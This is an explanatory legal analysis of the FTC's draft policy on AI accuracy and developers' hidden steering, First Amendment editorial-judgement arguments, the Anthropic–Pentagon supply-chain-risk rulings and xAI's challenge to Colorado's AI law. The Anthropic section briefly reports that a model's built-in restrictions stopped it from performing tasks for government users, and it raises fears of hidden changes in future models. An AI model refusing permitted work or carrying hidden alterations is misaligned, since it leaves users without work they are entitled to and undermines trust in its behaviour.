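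ZwillGen also asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong, and no agency could identify the best one. A similar problem arises when a developer trains a chatbot to stop flattering its users. The chatbot becomes more reliable, but a user who wanted agreement could say the developer had overridden their aim.

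This objection is strong against any test that requires the FTC to decide which of two opinions is better, but much weaker against a case about a developer's hidden instructions. If a company advertises an even-handed chatbot and tells the people rating its answers to prefer those that favour one party, the Commission can compare the advertisement with the instructions without knowing what a perfectly neutral answer would look like. Factual questions also have right answers, even if a model reaches them only through heavy engineering. Sayyed's proposal to limit the policy to verifiable claims, such as a developer's claim that its system consulted particular sources, would keep the most defensible part of the theory.

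Bias correction is harder to fit into the theory because it can improve accuracy. ZwillGen cites early facial recognition systems, which worked well on white men but less well on women and people with darker skin. Developers improved them partly by using more varied training data. A company that did this had no loss of accuracy to hide. The FTC could reply that it objects only to corrections that make results worse, but then it should not treat "equity" as a sign of deception, since the word can also describe corrections that make results better.

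The exemption for hallucinations has a similar weakness, because developers choose how readily a model guesses and how often it expresses uncertainty instead. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, warns that hallucinations may eventually become avoidable results of such choices. A company that allowed more guessing to make its chatbot seem helpful would be sacrificing accuracy for another goal, which the FTC calls deception in other cases.

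### Whether companies promised neutral answers

The draft's argument depends on an implied promise made across the whole industry, and Sayyed doubts that the FTC has shown that one exists. The Commission's 1983 policy on deception normally requires outside evidence, such as consumer surveys, when an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement itself. Slogans like "Meet your thinking partner" are closer to puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that people don't take literally. The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but they might rely on them just as much while expecting the developer to balance accuracy against safety, tone and legality. The Commission concedes in the draft that users often expect a system to have several aims.

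The factual record is also limited. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in its comment that the Commission did no independent fact-finding (NCLC, 2026). According to Sayyed, the main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

Moriarty raises an older problem. In *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC refused to treat a company's silence about a danger as deception merely because selling a product implies that it is safe. The Commission feared that this would extend deception almost without limit, and it treated the silence as an unfair practice instead. To treat hidden steering the same way, it would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and in the draft it takes no position on whether such steering is unfair.

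The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that chatbot companies already warn their users about errors. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users to confirm answers independently. These warnings make it harder to argue that the companies promised perfect accuracy. But users who know that a chatbot makes mistakes still don't know that its developer has given it an aim other than accuracy. A financial adviser who says that forecasts can be wrong still has to disclose being paid to recommend a particular fund. The warnings therefore protect companies much better against complaints about ordinary errors than against complaints about hidden steering.

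Critics also complain that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples concern equity, historical injustice and left-wing ideology, while it exempts many safety refusals without asking whether users expect them. Critics see this as a First Amendment problem too. Sayyed argues that, under deception law, the Commission should treat all hidden aims alike unless it has evidence that users expect some and not others.

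Applied consistently, the principle would reach well beyond politics. Moriarty notes that it would cover a chatbot that steered shoppers toward its developer's paid partners. FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile foreign government. The theory is most convincing in cases like the shopping chatbot, because the hidden aim is easy to identify and few users would expect it. If the FTC brought such a case first, critics would find it harder to accuse the agency of using deception law to police opinions.

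### Whether obeying a state law deceives anyone

The attorneys general object that buyers expect products to comply with the law. They argue that an employer who buys a screening tool expects it not to reject older applicants because of their age, so a vendor who removes that fault gives the employer what it paid for. On this view, the deception would be to sell a discriminatory tool as a lawful one. In 2023 the EEOC announced a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had automatically rejected people over a certain age.

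The argument that users probably expect a company to obey the law works well when a law requires a specific and familiar result. But the FTC could reply that users who know about a law may still not know what a developer did to comply with it. A broad ban on discriminatory outcomes, for example, leaves the developer to decide which data to reweight and how much accuracy to give up. And if a company sells one model nationwide, a correction made for Colorado also affects users in Texas, who may never have heard of the Colorado law.

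The pre-emption theory is the weakest part of the draft. Congress did not state in the FTC Act that it overrides state law, so the Commission relies on implied pre-emption. One form applies when a company can't obey both federal and state law. ICLE compares AI companies' position with that of the generic drug makers in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case. State law required those drug makers to change their warning labels, while federal rules stopped them from doing so on their own. AI companies, however, can obey both laws by making the change a state requires and telling users about it. The Commission accepts that an adequate notice prevents deception. The laws would conflict only if a state required a correction and also forbade the company to disclose it.

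The other form of conflict preemption applies when a state law is an obstacle to the purposes of Congress. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully or administer consistently. This is probably the FTC's best reply, since nobody can easily explain every effect of retraining a large model. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which offers companies a defence if they give adequate notice. Companies can obey both laws if such notice is practical, and they can't use the defence if it isn't.

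Courts have also grown more sceptical of arguments that federal law pre-empts state laws that obstruct its purpose, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC Act for decades. According to Moriarty, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, called this form of pre-emption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The FTC cannot settle the question with a policy statement, because courts decide whether federal law displaces state law and would not have to defer to the agency's view.

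The theory could also harm its present supporters. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, another law firm's analysis, warns that a later administration could use the same reasoning to override state laws it dislikes. For example, if a conservative state required chatbots to give its preferred account of a disputed subject, a future Commission could call that account a hidden distortion and claim that federal law overrides the requirement.

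## The case that shaping outputs is protected editorial judgement

In that example, a state legislature and a federal agency both try to decide what a chatbot tells people about a disputed subject. People who regard corrections as editorial judgement think the First Amendment bars both from doing so. On this view, a developer who decides what a model will and won't produce is doing an editor's work, and it is the government that acts improperly when it demands neutrality or accuracy.

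Like ZwillGen, people who hold this view deny that a chatbot has an accurate default setting. In a joint comment on the FTC's draft, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by collecting people's preferences between possible answers, so somebody has to decide which answers are better. If officials can overrule those decisions in the name of accuracy, the government does the editing instead, and users can't escape it by switching chatbots.

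The chatbot that names too many women chemists is much like a textbook that gives them too much space. The textbook might mislead readers, and reviewers could complain, but no agency could punish its author. Defenders of the editorial view accept that some developers will choose badly, but they worry more about an official who can punish errors, because that official also decides what counts as an error.

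Protection for editorial judgement covers choices that many of its supporters dislike. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by writers who said the Chinese search engine Baidu hid their work on democracy in China from American users. The judge treated the selection of search results as an editorial choice. Techdirt gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that advertises a Catholic worldview and also promises to tell the truth. The FTC might find those two claims contradictory, and a religious chatbot could then face a false advertising case for giving religious answers.

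### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws on content moderation in 2021, months after the largest social media companies suspended Donald Trump's accounts. Florida barred big platforms from banning candidates for office and from suppressing news organisations because of what they published. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Both states also required platforms to tell users why their posts were removed.

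Technology trade groups challenged both laws. One appeal court blocked most of Florida's, while another upheld Texas's because it held that content moderation is not speech. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back. The trade groups had challenged the laws as a whole, so the lower courts should have considered every service the laws might cover, such as direct messages and online marketplaces, and weighed the unconstitutional applications against the rest.

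Justice Kagan, with four other justices, then explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds. When Facebook ranks posts or removes those that break its rules, it produces its own compilation, much as a newspaper does. This is true even though Facebook carries most of what people submit. Texas wanted a better balance of views, but Kagan wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. That passage is the best authority for the editorial view, because a law requiring neutral chatbots would have the same purpose. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, replied that this part of the opinion does not bind lower courts.

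The Court left open how far the reasoning extends to algorithms. Kagan set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and don't apply the company's own content standards. Justice Barrett, who joined her opinion, questioned whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company simply tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and leaves the tool to identify them. Alito had similar doubts about algorithms whose decisions even their programmers can't explain.

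These doubts may help developers who correct their models, because writing a rule, rewarding answers that follow it and testing the results involves a much clearer human choice than releasing whatever the training data produced. If courts adopt Barrett's reasoning, deliberate steering could become the best-protected part of a model's behaviour, although the FTC's draft singles it out as deceptive. A chatbot also differs from a feed because it writes new sentences instead of arranging other people's posts. That might strengthen the developer's claim, since the words belong to no other speaker, or weaken it, since nobody at the company chose or read them.

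### Pressure to add filters

Officials can also interfere with editing by informally pressuring a company, which is called jawboning. They often want more filtering. The Supreme Court decided two cases about such pressure shortly before *Moody*.

In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, of offering Lloyd's of London lenient treatment over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices had to assume the allegations were true because the lower court had dismissed the case early. They held unanimously that an official may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not threaten the companies it depends on to punish or suppress its views. The same rule would apply to an official who threatened an AI company to make it filter out criticism of vaccines, or to make it remove such a filter.

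*Murthy v. Missouri* made such pressure hard to challenge. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to take down posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause future removals. Platforms had begun restricting similar posts before the officials got involved.

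Chatbot users would probably find this even harder to prove. They never see the unfiltered answer, whereas someone whose post disappears knows what the platform removed. AI companies also have their own reasons to filter, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. A developer would have better evidence of official threats, but may prefer to comply quietly if it needs the government's goodwill.

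### The speech objections to the FTC's draft

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think the FTC's draft could itself become a form of jawboning. They rely on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers lists of objectionable books. The commission could not ban anything, but the Supreme Court treated its notices as censorship because they carried a threat of prosecution. The groups argue that a non-binding policy statement can have the same effect, because a developer who can't predict what the FTC will consider accurate will avoid anything risky.

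Like other critics, they accuse the Commission of discriminating against one viewpoint by singling out left-wing aims. But they say they would object just as strongly if a later Commission used the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety. They accept that the President's order on "woke AI" may well be lawful as a rule about what federal agencies buy, but they object to applying similar ideas to everybody else's chatbots.

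The FTC took a similar view of its own powers in 2004, when it declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". According to Techdirt, Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, said the case would have required the agency to evaluate news content, which the First Amendment leaves to the public.

The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem, but opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" as a remedy.

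The dispute over disclosure is narrower. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. The advocacy groups argue that the draft would require more, because a developer would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They would prefer rules that require developers to disclose facts, such as a model's training sources. A rule requiring developers to publish their system prompts might also survive a legal challenge, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't require anyone to profess a belief. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts.

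A government could probably require the résumé vendor to give a notice describing the weights, because that notice is factual. Requiring the vendor to say that its product ranks legal compliance above accuracy would force it to condemn the product on a disputed point. If the FTC accepted factual notices, much of the compelled speech objection would disappear, but the complaint about viewpoint discrimination would remain.

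### Advertisements, job applications and loans

The editorial view gives much less protection to a company's claims about its model than to the model's outputs. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial advertising, and the critics of the FTC's draft support ordinary cases against it. The FTC acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its "robot lawyer" was comparable to a human one, and against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. The developer in the earlier example, who advertised an even-handed chatbot but trained it to favour one party, would be open to similar action.

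The advocacy groups say the remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, so the developer could drop the advertisement and keep the slant. That works for express claims but less well for the implied promise the FTC relies on. If a company makes that promise simply by selling a chatbot, it can stop making it only by telling users otherwise. The speech objection to a disclaimer therefore depends partly on whether the implied promise exists, which critics such as Sayyed doubt.

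The claim to editorial protection is weak for a model that scores people for jobs or loans. Rejecting an applicant is an act that the law can forbid, even if the employer does it through words. The Supreme Court explained in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, although it may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". In 1973 the Court let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. The columns helped employers discriminate illegally, although arranging a page is a typical editorial decision.

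A vendor that sends private rankings to an employer or lender has a weaker case than that newspaper. In 1985 the Court gave reduced protection to a false credit report about a building firm, because the report went to only five subscribers and concerned no public issue. Software companies can reply that their scores are opinions built from data, and xAI has challenged Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law on free speech grounds. But if every automated score counted as protected opinion, an employer could avoid much of Title VII by having software reject applicants.

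### Whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech

The editorial view also assumes that a chatbot's text is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She allowed claims over the product's design to proceed.

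The ruling does limited damage to the editorial view, because the judge left the question open for later in the case and let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. The advocacy groups' comment on the FTC's draft also relies on listeners' rights. If readers have a right to receive lawful information whoever or whatever produced it, a court could strike down a government's edits without deciding whether the chatbot or its developer is speaking.

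Developers may hesitate to claim the output as their own, because speakers are responsible for what they publish. Two days before the Florida decision, a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about mistakes, and because the journalist who received the answer didn't believe it. A company that called every answer its considered editorial judgement would find it harder to rely on such warnings.

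### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of these arguments have reached court in a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

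On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The Pentagon issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

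#### Two courts, two explanations

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was becoming more hostile in the press.

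Lin did not believe the security explanation. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it, and Anthropic can't alter a model after deployment. The government's remaining technical concern was that a future model might contain hidden changes.

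On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the court's First Amendment analysis. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had kept expanding the relationship and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Judge Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she dissented without reaching the speech claim.

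The two rulings draw opposite conclusions from much the same timeline, but they concern different measures. Lin was judging a package that included a government-wide ban and an order cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated work. A wish to punish was easier to infer because those measures went well beyond ending a contract. She also required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

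The statutes also differ. The one before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that nothing suggested malice.

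The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect other developers, because they all shape what their models will do. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, a federal agency might cite the restrictions a vendor trained into its model as evidence of a security risk. But the statute controls only what the government and its contractors buy, so an agency couldn't use it to dictate what the vendor offers the public.

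On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official insisted a week after Lin's ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. Lin's order had not covered the designation before the D.C. Circuit.

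#### Whether training is expression

Neither court decided whether shaping a model is itself speech. Lin expressly left aside Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination, and the D.C. Circuit treated the case as a contract dispute. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to supply a product isn't speech, even when the refusal is principled. It allows that a language model might differ from other products because developers build it partly out of expression.

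Anthropic writes a long statement of values, which it calls a constitution, and trains Claude to follow it. Özden (2026), then a law student, argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that both the writing and the training express the company's views, so a government can't compel Anthropic to train a model on values the company rejects. Özden relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The argument doesn't depend on whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech.

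The facts Lin found fit this theory poorly. She described the two disputed limits as purely contractual, which means the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to accept a term rather than to train a new model. The theory would apply much better to a law ordering developers to retrain their chatbots toward particular opinions.

Özden acknowledges that such protection could block useful laws as well as oppressive ones. It would stop Congress from requiring every model to support the sitting president, but it would also make it hard to ban companies from training robots to kill. Özden suggests that legislators could ban the killing instead and let the company decide how to prevent it. Laws on biased models can use the same approach. A state that bars employers from rejecting applicants because of race regulates the employers' conduct and leaves the vendor free to choose how to correct its model. A law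 telling developers which values to train into a chatbot would be much harder to defend.

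## The lawsuit over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law

In April 2026 xAI, the company that develops the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado, arguing that the state's algorithmic discrimination law required developers to train particular values into their models. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later and argued that the law made companies discriminate. Colorado replaced the law in May, before it took effect, and no court has ruled on either argument. The two complaints still matter because they apply the general arguments about discrimination and editorial judgement to a statute written specifically for AI.

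### What the 2024 law required

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care.

The law defined algorithmic discrimination as any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from using an AI system and disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. This covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination from their systems' intended and contracted uses. Deployers, the businesses that use the systems to make decisions, had to adopt risk-management policies and complete impact assessments, among other duties.

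Developers also had to publish a summary of how they managed these risks. If a developer found that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000, and only the attorney general could enforce the law.

The definition excluded the use of AI to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and this exclusion became central to the lawsuit. An employer's recruiting software could therefore show an engineering vacancy to more women without breaching the Colorado law, even if fewer men saw it as a result.

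Colorado's leaders had doubts about the law. When Polis signed it, he objected that discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent. In August 2025 Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce it, called it "really problematic". PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that legislators then postponed the start date from February to June 2026 without changing the duties. xAI quotes both men's remarks at length. The remarks are awkward for the state, but officials who think a law is unwise don't necessarily think it is unconstitutional.

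### xAI's claim that building a model is expression

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies mainly on the First Amendment. The company argues that developers make value judgements at every stage, when they choose training data, write sample answers, tell raters which answers to reward, draft system prompts and add filters.

It illustrates this with basketball. A newly trained model might link the word "basketball" to the Denver player Nikola Jokić with a strength of 0.6 and to Shai Gilgeous-Alexander of Oklahoma City with a strength of 0.3, based on how often the words appear together. The model would name Jokić if asked for the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City could train it on selected data until the link to Gilgeous-Alexander reached 0.9, and the model would then name him instead. Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows how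 a person's preference can end up in a model's numbers.

If these choices are expression, like the content moderation in *Moody*, a law that makes a developer change them interferes with the developer's speech. xAI says it could comply only by retraining or constraining Grok, for instance by reweighting training data or adding guardrails. It argues that the resulting model would promote Colorado's views on fairness, which the company does not share. It calls the exemption viewpoint discrimination because the state would penalise some unequal results but permit others that serve diversity. It also says users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers, whether or not an AI system can itself be a speaker.

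In its complaint, xAI describes Grok in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It first says that Grok is guided only by evidence and reason, and that Colorado is trying to introduce ideology. Later, to show that its choices are expressive, xAI says they reflect a "viewpoint-driven philosophy". This second description puts xAI at odds with the FTC, whose draft treats a developer's undisclosed aims as a departure from the accurate answers users expect.

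Some of xAI's evidence that chatbots express their makers' values is also weak. A blogger told four chatbots that a petrol station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there for fuel. Only Grok answered "drive". xAI infers that the others have "some form of eco-bias", but they more likely failed to account for the car having to be at the pump.

A bigger difficulty is that the law regulated decisions about people, where the claim to editorial protection is weakest. xAI says Grok falls under the law because recruiters use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it in underwriting.

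xAI's best reply is that the same underlying model serves recruiters and ordinary chatbot users, so retraining it for one group changes the answers that the other group gets. But the company already separates the two. Its consumer terms prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, credit or housing, while its business terms don't expressly do so. The duty of care extended only to intended and contracted uses, so xAI could have argued that the consumer chatbot was largely outside it. For business customers, it could have tried a different system prompt or a filter before retraining anything. Those measures would still have changed Grok's output, but only for the people using it to make the decisions Colorado wanted to regulate.

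xAI also attacks the required disclosures as compelled speech. PPC Land reports its argument that judging a model's risk of discrimination is inherently subjective, so the courts' more lenient rule for factual commercial disclosures should not apply. This is plausible for a statement about what counts as an unfair result, but less so for a description of the data a company used or the tests it ran. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block a Californian law on disclosing training data while xAI's challenge to it continued.

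The other claims concern the law's reach and clarity. xAI has no office in Colorado, but a single decision about a Colorado resident travelling in another state could have exposed it to liability. It also argues that terms such as "historical discrimination" are too vague to enforce fairly. Colorado could have fixed both problems without giving up its power to require corrections.

### The Justice Department's two claims

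xAI also alleged that the law violated equal protection, and this let the federal government in. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States may join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that it is of general public importance. The department asked to join on 24 April, Colorado did not oppose the request, and the judge granted it that day. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI.

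The Justice Department (2026) claims that Colorado compelled discrimination by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and authorised discrimination by exempting uses meant to advance diversity. Equal protection limits what a state can require of xAI and its customers, although it does not bind them.

The department argues that the law compels deployers through fear of liability. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the main passage of the department's complaint. In the department's account, a deployer has to monitor a system's results, assess the risk of unlawful differences and take corrective action, even though no court has found anything unlawful. Disparities inevitably appear, the deployer adjusts the system to remove them, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". About six weeks later, the Office of Legal Counsel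 used similar reasoning against the EEOC's guidelines.

### Recalibrating a neutral model

The firm with 400 places for 1,000 applicants shows how this might work. Suppose its model is not given applicants' group membership but selects people from B at half the rate of people from A. The firm's lawyers warn that the attorney general might call this algorithmic discrimination, so the firm sets separate pass marks, which move 60 places from A to B. The firm has replaced a rule that was neutral between applicants with one that is not, although no judge has found anything wrong with the original rule.

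If companies had responded this way, the department's description would have been accurate. Its argument is much weaker if companies had other ways to comply, and it depends on the idea that whatever one group gains from correction, another must lose.

That is true of the 400 places in a limited sense. Any change to a ranking moves some people above the cutoff and others below it, even a change unrelated to race, such as fixing a bug that misreads employment dates. To show that a correction discriminates, the department therefore has to show that people lost places because of their race or sex, not just that some people lost places.

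The hospital model that predicted cost illustrates the difference. If a care programme has a fixed number of places, correcting that model means some white patients lose their places because other patients are sicker, not because of their race.

Many decisions also have no fixed number of places to fill. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 50 reliable borrowers, most of them women, because it treats a career break for childcare as a sign of unreliability. If the lender corrects the error and has enough money to lend, it can approve all 50 and still approve everyone it approved before, so the men lose nothing and the lender gains good customers.

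xAI's own complaint weakens the department's argument further. To show that compliance would alter Grok's speech, the company lists methods that researchers have proposed for reducing bias in language models. If the training data contains the sentence "he worked as an engineer", a developer can add "she worked as an engineer". It can also rewrite the system prompt, suppress the parts of the network that contribute most to biased outputs, or reward unbiased answers during training. None of these methods requires the finished model to know an applicant's race or sex. They help xAI argue that Colorado was interfering with its editorial choices, but they make it harder for the government to argue that companies would have had to treat applicants differently by group.

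The department can reply that a developer who adds sentences about women is still considering sex, and that a race- or sex-conscious purpose is enough to make the correction discriminatory. Justice Scalia made this argument in the New Haven case, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it for employers. The department therefore needs a broader legal rule than its example suggests, one that treats even a neutral redesign as discrimination if it is meant to narrow a gap.

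### Colorado's best answers

Colorado has not yet defended the law in court. Its answer to xAI's complaint was due on 12 June 2026, but the court suspended the deadline in April, and the docket as updated on 16 November lists no brief defending the law. The state's strongest arguments can be drawn from the statute's wording.

Most importantly, the law covered only *unlawful* impact. If the firm's model measured what the job required, and no equally good model had a smaller gap, the firm could have kept it. If the firm had found the equally accurate model that selects 280 people from A and 120 from B, reasonable care might have required it to switch. The switch would have moved a net 20 places, with one pass mark for everyone.

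xAI tells the court that the definition reached "raw statistical imbalances". Yet when the company quotes the part of the definition that deals with impact, it keeps the word "unlawful" attached to it.

This answer shows that the law did not punish every gap, but doesn't fully resolve the complaint about pressure. A company had to guard against foreseeable *risks* of unlawful impact, so it would have had to guess what a court might later decide. With penalties of $20,000 per violation, a cautious company might have removed a gap it could have defended. The Supreme Court worried about the same incentive in the New Haven case, but it did not strike down the ban on disparate impact.

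Colorado could also point out that the same definition banned unlawful differential *treatment*. A firm that gave A and B separate pass marks would have risked breaking both the state law it was trying to obey and the federal ban on different cut-offs in employment tests, so the duty of reasonable care could hardly have required separate marks. That duty would have pushed companies toward better data, more relevant prediction targets and searches among alternative models, because these don't depend on an applicant's race when the model makes a decision.

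If a court accepted both answers, the department's first claim would become a challenge to disparate-impact law in general. Colorado's law would have required companies to take care to avoid results that other laws already prohibit. A judge who found even that duty unconstitutional would have trouble explaining why Title VII's disparate-impact rules are constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel would welcome a conclusion that they aren't, but the Supreme Court has so far avoided the question.

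#### The diversity exemption

The exemption is harder for Colorado to defend. The state's best point is that it concerned pools, a limit the Justice Department omits when it describes the exemption as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms. Advertising a vacancy more widely enlarges an applicant pool without deciding who gets the job, and the New Haven majority left room for such efforts. The exemption only kept the conduct from counting as algorithmic discrimination under this statute. It did not change what federal law prohibited, so a man rejected because of his sex could still have sued under Title VII.

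But the exemption also mentioned customers and participants. For a training scheme with 50 places, the pool of participants might be the 50 people admitted, so expanding it "to increase diversity" could mean choosing them partly by race. The state would then have protected only some people from discriminatory software. Colorado would also have struggled to justify the exemption's aims under strict scrutiny, because the 2023 admissions ruling rejected diversity as a justification and *Callais* requires something more specific than "historical discrimination".

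The state could still argue that the exemption did not classify anyone by race and only left some private choices unregulated. This is the closest question in the case, but it would not necessarily have decided whether the whole law stood. A court that found the exemption invalid might have struck out only that part and left the duty of reasonable care in place.

Even if the department had won completely on race, part of the duty might have survived, because the law also covered age and disability. As with the age claims against Workday, the equal protection argument would largely not have applied to a correction that helped older applicants.

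### The stay and the replacement law

On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge paused the case at the parties' request. The order bars Colorado from starting an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block the law while the case continues. xAI has yet to file that motion. The judge gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not say whether xAI was likely to win.

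The order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording isn't limited to xAI.

Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. This removes the provisions that might have forced companies to correct their models, including the duty to which the diversity exemption was an exception.

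The remaining requirements are mostly about telling people how a decision was made. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business must give notice before it uses a covered system to materially influence an important decision. If the result is unfavourable, the business must describe the system's role in plain language and tell the person about their rights. A rejected applicant in group B could learn that software had ranked the applications and could ask how to correct a wrong employment date. The applicant could not demand that the firm correct the score itself, and the new law would not require the firm to do anything about B's lower selection rate.

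Companies still have some reason to correct biased models, because Colorado's ordinary discrimination law continues to apply. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that developers and deployers will share liability in state discrimination cases according to fault. A developer is liable only if its customer used the system as intended. xAI may find this hard to challenge, since it told the court that existing laws, including Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, were a less restrictive way to fight discrimination. But it described those laws as bans on intentional discrimination.

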